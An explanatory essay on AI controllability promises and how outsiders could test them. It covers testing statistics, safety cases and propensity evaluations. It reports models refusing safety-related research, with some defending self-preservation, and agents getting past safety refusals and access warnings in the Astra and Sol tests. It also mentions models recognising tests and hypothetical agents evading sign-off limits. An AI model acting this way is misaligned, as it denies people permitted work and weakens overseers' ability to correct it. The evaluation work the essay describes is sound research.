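# Controllability as a corporate promise and how outsiders could verify it

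## What do AI companies promise when they call a system controllable?

An AI system is controllable if a person, or some other agent outside the system, can correct, limit or stop it. Since late 2025, several of the largest AI companies have publicly promised controllability, or something that sounds much like it.

The promises concern AI models, which are very large computer programs whose behaviour comes from training on data. Engineers don't write that behaviour line by line, so when a model does something strange, they can't look up the faulty line and fix it. In a chat window, a model answers questions. It becomes an agent when it is given tools, such as a browser or a command line (where one types instructions to a computer), and left to work through a task over many steps. An agent can send an email or place an order before anyone has reviewed the action. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google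 DeepMind and other companies that train the most capable general-purpose models are called frontier developers.

### How control became a selling point

Until the autumn of 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI about as capable as a person at most mental work) and capped the computing power it could use to train a model, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. After those limits were lifted, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a team on 6 November 2025 to build "humanist superintelligence". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human performance. Goldman and Kahn read "humanist" as a deliberate contrast with OpenAI and with Meta, which had renamed its AI effort Meta Superintelligence Labs that June. They also called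 superintelligence "better marketing than science" for the time being, since no such system existed.

Microsoft also had a commercial reason to talk about control. The most powerful models sometimes act unpredictably, so a business that uses one for critical work has to pay people to customise it, build guardrails around it and monitor it. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, argued that this had slowed adoption, and that Microsoft's customers would gladly accept average intelligence with superhuman reliability. He thought Suleyman's concern about safety was genuine, but that it also happened to suit Microsoft's commercial interests.

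Reliability and controllability are different things to want from software. Software is reliable if it rarely needs an intervention, and controllable if the intervention works when somebody makes it. A customer could have software that is very reliable but barely controllable, and would find out only when an intervention failed.

By September 2026, AI companies were arguing about control. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for a slowdown in AI development, and Amodei warned that swarms of agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Microsoft's leaders made similar calls, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta subtly disagreed, according to The Information's *Is Anthropic Making Claude Too Human to Control?* Days later, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said the way Anthropic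 trains Claude, its family of models, could make AI impossible to control (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*). In November, Amodei accused rival chief executives of dealing in slogans, and Suleyman agreed with him despite his earlier criticism of Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

That same September, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Behind the Curtain* that AI's makers concede they cannot fully control their systems because they do not fully understand them. So the industry that offers control as a feature also describes it as an unsolved problem. The offer and the admission can both be sincere only if they are about different things, and the word "control" often leaves it unclear whether they are.

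### What the word means, and what it does not

ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 AI vocabulary from the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, defines controllability as a property of a system that allows a human or another external agent to intervene in its functioning. The definition at the head of this section is nearly the same. In 2024 the two bodies published a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, on the controllability of automated AI systems. It addresses engineering questions, including whether the controller can observe the system's state, how control passes from the machine to the person, what resources the handover requires, and how to verify that it works.

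The definition does not require the outside agent to be human, so a system that only another program can shut off still counts as controllable, though few people would call it "under human control". The definition also covers only whether an intervention is possible, not whether the system behaves well when left alone.

That second matter is alignment, the degree to which a model's own aims and behaviour match what its developers intend. An agent that buys supplies for a hospital might halt whenever staff tell it to, but have learned in training to split large orders into small ones, which keeps each below the sum that needs a manager's signature. This agent is controllable but misaligned. Another agent might buy just what the hospital would want, through a system that offers no way to cancel or pause. It is aligned, at least so far, but nobody controls it. OpenAI has made a version of this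 second point about superintelligence. Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

The same hospital agent helps with the other neighbours of the word:

- Steerability is how readily a model follows instructions about the manner of its work. The staff can tell the agent to prefer local suppliers, and it does. When OpenAI wrote in 2023, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, that individual users should have "a lot of control" over how their AI behaves, it meant roughly this. A user may have any number of such settings and no way to stop a task that is already running.
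- Human oversight is an arrangement among people. Somebody watches the agent and has the time and authority to step in. If the stop button works but nobody is on shift, the hospital has a controllable agent and no oversight.
- Containment limits what the system can reach, for instance by capping the agent's budget or cutting it off from the internet. A well-contained agent may ignore every instruction and still do little damage.

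Companies do not keep to these boundaries. Suleyman (2025), *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, the essay published with Microsoft's announcement, treats control as part of containment. In the essay, to contain a system is to "secure and control" it, and to align it is to make it "care" enough about humans not to harm them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, used "control" more broadly. Compton (2026), *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*, reports that in September 2026 he said superintelligence must stay under human control and also called for greater enterprise control over AI models. Enterprise control is a business customer's power over the technology it uses. Customers can reasonably want this, but it has little to do with whether anyone can stop a superintelligence.

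### Four kinds of promise

The companies' statements fall into four groups, based on what would make them false: aspirations, claims about a current product, pledges to follow a process, and conditional pledges to stop.

Most of the best-known statements about control are aspirations. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* says that powerful systems "must remain safe, aligned with human intent, and subject to human control". In *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November 2026, the company stated its core belief that AI should "ensure that people remain in control of the future". Goldman and Kahn described Safe Superintelligence, the startup that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, as dedicated to building superintelligence and making sure that it remains controllable. They also noted that Anthropic had a team researching how to control a superintelligence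 that did not yet exist.

A stated aspiration is false only if the company does not hold it. Evidence of that could include internal messages in which executives treat control as just something to tell the press, or conduct that nobody with the stated aim would choose. A runaway system would not be enough, since a company can sincerely aim at control and fail. The promise also shifts from control of a system to "control of the future", which is something a society has or lacks. OpenAI could build a model with a perfect off switch and still leave most people with very little say over the future.

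Claims about existing products are more modest and far easier to check. Also in November 2025, Microsoft announced Agent 365 for businesses that run many agents. It described the product as a "control plane" where a company's IT staff can list the agents at work, decide what each can access, and monitor what they do. A customer can test this in an afternoon by blocking an agent and checking whether it keeps working, or by looking for agents on the network that the list omits. The claim is narrow because it covers the agent's permissions, not the aims of the model inside.

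Microsoft AI presents its current models on a home page headed "Humanist Superintelligence", with praise from corporate customers such as the advertising group WPP further down. In the line under the heading, Microsoft promises "powerful, efficient models" but does not mention control, so it has made no false claim about the models on sale. A hurried buyer could still think these models have the controllability that Microsoft has promised for the superintelligence.

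A pledge to follow a process commits a company to certain steps but not to a result. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft aims to keep humans in meaningful control and is meant to guide the company's model development from 2027. Microsoft would break this pledge if its developers ignored the code when building a model from 2027 or later. To check, outsiders would need to see how the developers worked as well as the finished model. Even a company that followed the whole code could still build a system it cannot control, if the code is not good enough.

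OpenAI's post of 30 November contains two principles, which Downes (2026) quotes in a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*. One is that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The other is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. The post also refers to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick for progress. Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the whole thing "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

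Downes has a point about the first principle. Faisal explained that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows, and a limit does little to constrain developers if it depends on their own confidence. The second principle is better than he allows, because a company could visibly fail to meet it if someone else set the thresholds and decided what counts as "sufficient". But OpenAI offered both principles as a starting point for standards that all developers would share, so for now they are proposals. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all pleaded for strict limits on the same day that week, although asking for limits does not commit a company to follow them.

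The boldest statements are conditional pledges to stop. Altman and Brockman wrote that "We would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its own future, and they called this a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make. Nadella said AI is not worth pursuing unless it helps humanity and stays under human control (Free Press Journal, *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*). Suleyman has said that Microsoft will halt systems that might go rogue (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*). On the day of OpenAI's post, he said more generally that "if we can’t align it we should not build it" (The News International, *Microsoft executives draw a red line*, 2026).

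A company breaks such a pledge if the condition is met and it carries on anyway. The pledge therefore depends largely on the condition, which is its most loosely worded part. It is unclear who decides that Microsoft "can't" align a system. Developers often learn how a model behaves only after building it, when it is too late to decide not to build it. Suleyman's condition is also about alignment, so it may not cover a system that behaves well but that nobody can stop.

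In an earlier essay, from November 2025, Suleyman wrote that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he had met had a reassuring answer to how to guarantee that superintelligence is safe. Read strictly, that seems to meet his pledge's condition for stopping, yet Microsoft went ahead. He probably means that the pledge concerns a particular system that has proved impossible to align, and that research may continue in the meantime. Amodei also wrote that week that developers can make the risks very small but never "precisely zero", and no company could work under a condition that demanded zero. Somebody therefore has to specify how much risk is too much, and none of these pledges contains a figure.

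### One Microsoft sentence, word by word

The best-known of these statements shows how much a promise can depend on small words. *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (Suleyman, 2025) describes humanist superintelligence as "advanced AI designed to remain controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to humanity".

This is worded as a definition of a category that had no members when he wrote it, and that alone makes it hard to refute. If a Microsoft system escaped control, the company could say that the system was never humanist superintelligence. The term "advanced AI" does not specify a model or level of capability, so it is unclear whether the promise covers anything Microsoft sells today.

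"Designed to" describes an intention, and a system designed to be controllable may still turn out not to be. The phrase has some content, though, because designing for control leaves evidence in the decisions engineers make and the performance they give up. Suleyman told Albergotti that some capability would have to be given up. In the essay he also describes restricting systems to specific domains and placing real limits on their autonomy. His example is Microsoft's diagnostic system, which solved 85 percent of a medical journal's published case challenges, against about 20 percent for human doctors. A system that only diagnoses has few ways to act on the world. Outsiders can largely see for themselves whether Microsoft's later models keep to narrow domains.

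"Remain" is the hardest word in the sentence to satisfy, because a single test on the day of release is not enough. Suleyman accepts this in the essay, where he writes that people would have to contain and align a self-improving system "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity". In an interview for Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, he also said that Microsoft was pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make themselves more capable, and that he expected it to improve performance. Each round of self-improvement changes the system, so "remain", taken literally, commits Microsoft to establishing control again after every round. The sentence does not specify how often Microsoft would do this or what test it would use.

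"Controllable" leaves open who controls the system and what that control involves. The controller might be Microsoft, the business that bought the system, the person using it or a government, and these parties will sometimes want opposite things. Control might mean stopping the system completely, correcting it or limiting what it may access, and it might take a second or a week. "Aligned" similarly leaves open whose aims count, and "firmly" only adds emphasis. "In service to humanity" is also unclear, because instructions come from customers rather than humanity as a whole. For example, it is hard to say whether the phrase covers a system that faithfully serves one hospital against another.

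Elsewhere in the essay, Suleyman makes a much stronger claim than "designed to". He calls humanist superintelligence "a subordinate, controllable AI", one that "can’t open a Pandora’s Box". A single escape would refute that claim, and by his own account of the state of safety research, nobody yet knew how to back it up. The "designed to" sentence commits Microsoft to an effort to build for control and to continue that effort for as long as the system runs. It doesn't specify who would hold the controls or who would have to tell the public if they stopped working.

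## What would count as evidence that a system is controllable?

Nobody could run a test of "designed to remain controllable", because the phrase leaves out most of what a tester would need to know. A testable version has to fill in six blanks:

- which system it covers, down to the model version, its tools and its permissions
- who controls the system
- which interventions work (instructing it, correcting it, interrupting it, shutting it down, rolling back what it has done)
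- under what conditions they work
- how fast they work
- how often they may fail

Imagine a company that sells a coding agent, which writes and edits software for business customers. Its complete claim might run as follows:

> The customer's engineer on duty can interrupt version 3.2 of the agent at any moment while it works on any task of up to eight hours, with a command line and permission to edit the customer's code. The agent and every program it has started then halt within 30 seconds. This fails in at most one attempt in 10,000.

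Most of these words close a loophole. Because the claim is about version 3.2, evidence for it doesn't automatically apply to version 3.3. "Every program it has started" covers the case in which the agent stops but a script it launched keeps deleting files. An agent could wipe a database in 30 seconds, so some customers would want a shorter time limit. Without a failure rate, either a single failed stop would refute the claim, or the company could dismiss any number of failed stops as rare exceptions.

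The claim covers only interruption. Correction would need a separate claim, which is probably harder to support because an agent that halts on command may resume the same behaviour when restarted. Engineers can roll back some of an agent's actions, such as changes to code, but not others, such as sending an email.

OpenAI's *Control Room*, a post from November 2026, makes a real claim of control and gives several of the details such a claim needs. It says that Control Room, a central system that tracks the jobs models run on OpenAI's research infrastructure, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps. Another model monitors the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and it can raise an alert or pause the job. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's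 ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests more output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses. A cache of earlier permissions can delay the refusal by up to 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests by default.

That is far more specific than Microsoft's sentence about humanist superintelligence. An outsider would still want to know how often a stop takes longer than 35 seconds or fails. Halting a model's output also may not halt everything the model has started, because a script that is already running may need no further output from the model. And the claim covers research jobs, while OpenAI handles its public products separately. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* makes a similar division, with sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) for research,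 alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment for public release. A fast, reliable stop in the laboratory is therefore weak evidence that the public products are controllable.

### How much a passed test is worth

A passed test is evidence of controllability only if controllable systems pass it more often than uncontrollable ones do. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a controllable system passes, divided by the probability that an uncontrollable one does. Multiplying one's earlier odds that the system is controllable by this ratio gives the odds one should hold after a pass.

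Suppose a customer thinks the coding agent has a 50% chance of meeting its claim, or odds of 1 to 1. The agent then passes a test that 95% of controllable agents and 20% of uncontrollable agents pass. The other 5% of controllable agents fail for reasons unrelated to controllability, such as faulty test equipment. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75, so the odds become 4.75 to 1, a probability of 4.75 / 5.75, or about 83%.

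If uncontrollable agents instead pass 90% of the time, the ratio falls to 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, and a pass raises the customer's confidence only to about 51%. Passing this test is almost no evidence of controllability, whereas passing the earlier one was informative, even though controllable agents pass both at the same rate.

A test can easily end up worthless because an agent with faulty controls would pass it too. For example, if the tester presses stop while the agent is editing a single file, nearly any agent will halt, including one whose stop button doesn't reach the programs it has launched. A better test would have the agent launch several programs before the tester presses stop. When a company announces that its agent passed a test, it is useful to ask how often a faulty agent would have passed. The company can find out by building agents with deliberate faults and counting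 how many the test catches.

A failure on the informative test would have changed the customer's estimate much more. Only 5% of controllable agents fail it, against 80% of uncontrollable ones, so even odds would drop to 1 to 16, or about 6%. After the pass, a sceptic who had given the claim a 10% chance should raise that to about 35%, so two people who start from different estimates can read the same result correctly and still disagree about whether to buy the agent.

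Two passes on unrelated tests, each with a ratio of 4.75, would raise the customer's confidence that the agent is controllable from 50% to about 96%. Repeating the same test may add almost nothing, because a fault that the test can't detect will escape it every time. Selective publication weakens the evidence even more. If a company runs ten unrelated tests of this quality and publishes only a pass, an uncontrollable agent has an 89% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰), so the published pass is little evidence that the agent is controllable.

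### What a clean record allows

The company might next interrupt the agent 1,000 times and find that it halts every time. How high could the true failure rate still be?

Call the failure rate p, and assume that each trial is independent of the others and has the same chance of failing. The chance of one clean trial is 1 − p, and the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty piece of luck:

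(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If an agent stops when told to in all of 1,000 independent trials, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate of about 3 / 1,000, or 0.3%. If customers run the agent a million times a day, a 0.3% failure rate means 3,000 failed stops a day if every run needs one stop, or 30 if only one run in a hundred does. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 1,000 trials without a failure can't establish that.

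The claim for the coding agent allows one failure in 10,000 attempts, so by the rule of three the company needs about 30,000 clean trials. At ten minutes a trial, one machine would take roughly seven months, but 100 machines could finish in about two days, which is an ordinary amount of testing for a software company. If a single trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7 / n, so the company needs about 47,000 trials with no second failure.

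### Why testing cannot certify very rare failures

One failed stop in 10,000 may be tolerable when the worst outcome is a ruined day's work. When a failure could kill many people, society usually wants a much lower failure rate. The usual standard for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that complex software meets such a standard.

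They began with the best possible news, which is software that has run for some time t₀ without failing. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they derived the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for some period without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next equal period is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, for example, there is an even chance of one in the next 1,000. For even odds that the system will survive a billion hours, the observer would need to have already watched it run for a billion hours without a failure, which is about 114,000 years.

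An observer who starts out confident needs less testing, but then most of the final confidence comes from the starting belief. In one example, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but is willing to test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

Butler and Finelli at NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long a test would have to last. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, the first failure would take more than a million years on average to appear with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 also acknowledges the difficulty of showing very high reliability by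 statistical testing.

Littlewood and Strigini examined the main other kinds of evidence that might close the gap and found that each helps only modestly. One is a developer's good record. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer started with no opinion, the chance of success next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). If a company's last five models all proved controllable, there would still be a one-in-seven chance that the next one is not, and even that assumes it resembles the earlier ones. Mathematical proof can be much stronger, but it applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. Combining several kinds of evidence raises confidence further, though in their view not dramatically.

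They left open the possibility that very dependable systems exist. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. People knew how dependable the switches were because very many of them had been in service, but putting many copies into service is a poor way to learn about a failure that must not happen even once.

### Which assumptions fail for AI agents

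AI agents are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because many copies can run at once. To show a failure rate below one in a billion, a company would need about three billion trials without a failure. At ten minutes each, a million copies running in parallel would finish in three weeks. That would be expensive, but it wouldn't mean waiting a million years. However, the calculation relies on the rule of three, and agents violate several of its assumptions.

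One assumption is that the chance of failure stays constant. Butler and Finelli pointed out that if it changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each stage of the mission, which takes even more testing. Agents do seem to change over a long task. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI found that one of its models remembered instructions less reliably in long runs, and altered the training to improve this. The coding agent's customer might therefore learn little about hour seven of a task from a million clean trials of the first ten minutes.

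The trials also have to resemble actual use, and nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose agent will be used. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI then built new tests from those failures. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations with new safeguards, the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The replay is good evidence about failures OpenAI already knew of, but it can't be used to estimate the rate of failures nobody has thought of yet. Attackers make this problem worse because they deliberately search for inputs the testers missed.

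The system also has to stay the same throughout the trials. Companies update models and add tools, and customers change permissions. Even a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule that out except another long period without failures. So a company that patches the agent after trial 29,000 can't run another 1,000 and claim 30,000 clean trials for the patched version.

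Failures in use also aren't necessarily independent. If a million copies of the agent share a weakness, and a popular software package contains the text that triggers it, 3,000 attempts to stop them might fail within the same minute. Unlike ordinary software, some AI models can also detect that they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result.

All this affects a stop mechanism less than it affects the agent's own behaviour. If the machinery that halts the agent sits outside the model, as Control Room does, much of it is ordinary software with a narrow job. Butler and Finelli made one exception to their pessimism, for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can be tested quickly. They put the necessary test time at 16 days for a system that receives one input a month and can be tested in a tenth of a second per trial. An emergency stop is somewhat similar, although each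 trial of a 30-second stop takes much longer than that. Companies should therefore be able to support the claim "we can cut this agent off" much better than "this agent will accept correction", provided that the agent cannot interfere with the machinery.

### GenCtrl: a formal estimate of what users can steer

Control theory, the branch of mathematics behind autopilots and thermostats, has its own definition of controllability. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) applied it to generative models, which produce text or images. The team, most of whom work at Apple, thought developers were inventing ways to steer these models without first checking whether the models can be steered.

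They treat a conversation as a control process. It starts from some opening text, the user sends prompts, and after each response a measuring program assigns the output a value, such as a formality score between 0 and 1. A value is reachable from an opening if some sequence of prompts produces it. The model is controllable over a range of values if every value in the range is reachable from every opening. Nobody can try every prompt, so the algorithm takes samples:

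1. It draws a number of openings at random.
2. From each opening it runs many conversations with randomly drawn requests, and records the values that come out.
3. It keeps only the values that turned up from every opening.

The method comes with a guarantee, whose logic is close to that of the rule of three. Suppose there are N possible values (for a continuous score, N small intervals), and ignore any value that comes up in less than a share p of conversations. A value that comes up at least that often has a chance of at most (1 − p)ᵐ of staying hidden through m conversations. With N values, the chance that any of them stays hidden is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below a chosen level δ, the tester needs

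m ≥ log(δ / N) / log(1 − p)

and at least N conversations in any case. For ten values, with p and δ both at 5%, 104 conversations from each opening are enough.

A further theorem gives the number of openings. Since no sample can establish that a value is reachable from literally every opening, the researchers settle for a share of at least 1 − α. The number of openings k has to satisfy

k ≥ log(ε × δ′) / log(1 − α)

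where ε limits how much the estimate may wrongly include and δ′ is the accepted chance of drawing too unlucky a set of openings. With α at 10% and the other two at 5%, this comes to 57. Errors add up across openings, so the tester has to examine each one at much more than 95% confidence. If all 57 had only 95%, the guarantee for the whole estimate would shrink to about 5%. The theorems require no knowledge of what happens inside the model.

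Cheng and colleagues found that control was fragile even on simple tasks. They asked three small language models for stories of a given formality and told each model, over up to five turns, whether it had been too formal or too informal. None of the models could reach the full range of formality without examples to imitate. With five examples, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma3-4B could by the fifth turn, but Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B could not. The models also tended to overshoot after feedback.

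A model that can reach a value may not produce it on request. Larger Qwen models covered more of the range than smaller ones, but when asked for a particular formality without examples, the largest one tested still missed by about 0.25 on average. Picking a formality at random would miss by about 0.33. Results also varied by task. For example, Gemma3-4B did very well at producing strings of a requested length but matched requested formality poorly. When asked for a specific number of objects between 0 and 20, the best image model had a median error of about 3.5.

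These are small models, and Cheng and colleagues state that the guarantees don't transfer to a new set of prompts, openings or measurements. The numbers don't indicate how well frontier models follow instructions at the end of 2026. The paper's more lasting contribution is to show that somebody can estimate how controllable a model is, with a stated margin of error.

The experiments measure steerability, though, and the coding agent needs a reliable stop button. One could apply the mathematics to the agent by taking "halted within 30 seconds" and "still running" as the two possible values, and the states of half-finished tasks as the openings. But a value is reachable if *some* input leads to it, while a stop button has to work every time someone presses it. The method also ignores rare outputs, which makes sense for measuring what a user can get from a model, but a rare output may be the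 one that matters for safety. With α at 10%, the method may fail from one opening in ten. Tightening α to the agent's one in 10,000, with the other settings unchanged, would take about 60,000 openings, so the formal method, like plain testing, needs many trials to establish a low failure rate.

### Putting the evidence together in a safety case

No single test covers the coding agent's whole claim, so someone has to explain how the separate pieces of evidence together support it. Other industries do this with a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Frontier AI adopted the idea fairly recently. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough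 to develop or deploy. *Safety Cases* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute) argues that such cases can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers, and lists open questions about how to construct them.

OpenAI wants safety cases even earlier, during training. In August 2026 it was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores) while it gathered more evidence of alignment, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The following month, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

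OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity. That doubt is fair, and it is a reason to use the term "safety case" carefully, since a document can have the headings of one without an argument strong enough to support its conclusion. Readers of Anthropic's risk reports, which assess the catastrophic risks from its models, also have to ask whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

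A safety case has claims, arguments and evidence. The main claim is at the top, and the argument breaks it into smaller claims that together would make it true. Each of these needs evidence or a further argument. For the coding agent, the case might rest on four smaller claims:

- The stop signal reaches the agent and every program it has started. The evidence is the 30,000 clean trials.
- The agent can't block the signal. The company supports this with a review of the agent's permissions and with attempts by its own testers to make the agent disable the stop.
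- The trials resemble customers' real tasks, including the long ones. Here the company compares the trials with records of actual use.
- The engineer on duty can send the signal at any moment. The company has run unannounced drills with customers.

The main claim is true only if all four supporting claims are true, so it can't be more probable than the least probable of them. If three are 99% likely and the fourth is 50% likely, the main claim is at most 50% likely, however many more trials the company runs to support the other three.

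The company might add a second stop that cuts off the agent's computer, so that the signal no longer has to work every time. If each stop fails once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But the company would also need evidence that the failures are independent. Littlewood and Strigini reported that programs written by separate teams for the same job fail together more often than they would by chance, partly because the same inputs are hard for all of them.

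Now suppose a customer discovers that the agent can send work to a build server, a separate machine that assembles and tests software, and that the stop signal doesn't reach it. All 30,000 trials were clean and honestly reported, but none of them used a build server. The first of the smaller claims is therefore unsupported for that kind of work, and so is the main claim that every program would halt. The company can extend the stop signal to the build server and test again, or remove the agent's permission to use one. It can also rewrite the claim to exclude build servers. That would be honest, but customers who rely on one would have no promise that the agent's work there will stop.

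## What can behavioural tests and control evaluations show?

A working stop button is useful only if somebody knows in time that they should press it. The coding agent's customer therefore also needs to know how the agent behaves when nobody is interrupting it, and whether anyone would notice if it did something harmful. Developers and outside evaluators run two kinds of test for this. In a propensity test, they give a model an opportunity to misbehave and record whether it does. In a control evaluation, they assume that the model might try to cause harm and measure whether the safeguards around it would prevent or catch the attempt.

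A bank could check for theft in the same two ways. It could test its cashiers by leaving cash out and seeing whether any of them takes it, or it could test its cameras by hiring someone to steal and seeing whether the cameras catch the thief. The camera result still holds when the cashiers change, as long as no thief is cleverer than the hired one.

### Giving a model the chance to misbehave

In a propensity test, an evaluator gives a model a task, some tools and a temptation, such as a forbidden shortcut to the goal. Evaluators usually simulate the environment so that the model can't do any real damage. They count the runs in which the model takes the shortcut. Since there may be thousands of runs, another model often grades them first, and people check the ones it flags.

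The UK government tests frontier models through its AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls finding out what a model will do "a significantly harder scientific problem" than finding out what it can do. A coding agent that deletes a database in a capability test has shown that it can. If it leaves the database alone in a propensity test, it may have no tendency to delete databases, but the test may also have given it too little incentive to delete one, or the agent may have recognised the test.

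OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains one of the largest propensity tests. OpenAI had Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol redo the last step of 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, while another model simulated the responses of their tools. A monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%), and neither received any at level 4.

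If the two models were equally likely to set off the monitor, a split as uneven as 34 to 73 would happen by chance only about once in 4,000 tries. So the drop in flags is real, but it may overstate the drop in misbehaviour. The monitor relied on the models' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra's contains less incriminating evidence than Sol's, so the monitor may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour.

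Astra did better than Sol in two smaller tests of how the models behave when something blocks them. After an automatic safety check had refused a command, Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. After a warning or an access error, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally surround the model. Still, 19% is high for a customer who expects an agent to respect every warning.

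A good result in such a test is evidence that the model rarely misbehaves in similar situations, or that it does so less than its predecessor. It doesn't show how the model behaves in situations that nobody simulated.

### The UK institute's simulated AI lab

AI companies increasingly use models to help research the safety of later models. A model that quietly did this work badly could leave its successors harder to correct. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would do this: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. Newer models have replaced all four, but AISI still uses the method.

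Each model played a research assistant inside Anthropic, working through an imitation of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A second copy of Sonnet 4.5, the evaluator, simulated the lab entirely in text. It followed a description of the scenario and wrote both the human researcher's messages and the results of the tested model's commands. If the tested model refused or expressed suspicion, the evaluator could rewind the conversation and try another approach.

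The team built its scenarios by varying four things:

- the purpose of the research, which might be to reduce a model's self-preservation or its tendency to report users to the authorities without good cause, or something ordinary such as better mathematics
- the job itself, for example writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor
- whether the model to be changed was the tested model or a different one
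- whether the tested model worked with a user or alone

They scored three behaviours, which were sabotage, refusal to help, and signs that the model suspected a test.

The team found no sabotage. The automatic grader flagged a small share of runs, but people who read a sample of these judged them all false alarms. In most of them, the model had made a poor choice and given a reasonable justification for it. The team could not completely rule out that some were attempts at sabotage, but thought it more likely that the model had misunderstood the scenario.

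Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often declined to help, Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. The purpose of the research mattered most to how often the first two models refused. They turned down safety-related work far more often than ordinary work, but whether the research would change the tested model itself made no overall difference. In some replies they defended the behaviour the researchers wanted to remove, for example by arguing that self-preservation is sometimes valid. In others they objected that a model should not help to train itself, or that such broad changes needed human approval. Sonnet 4.5 even refused to help the team format some text for the study.

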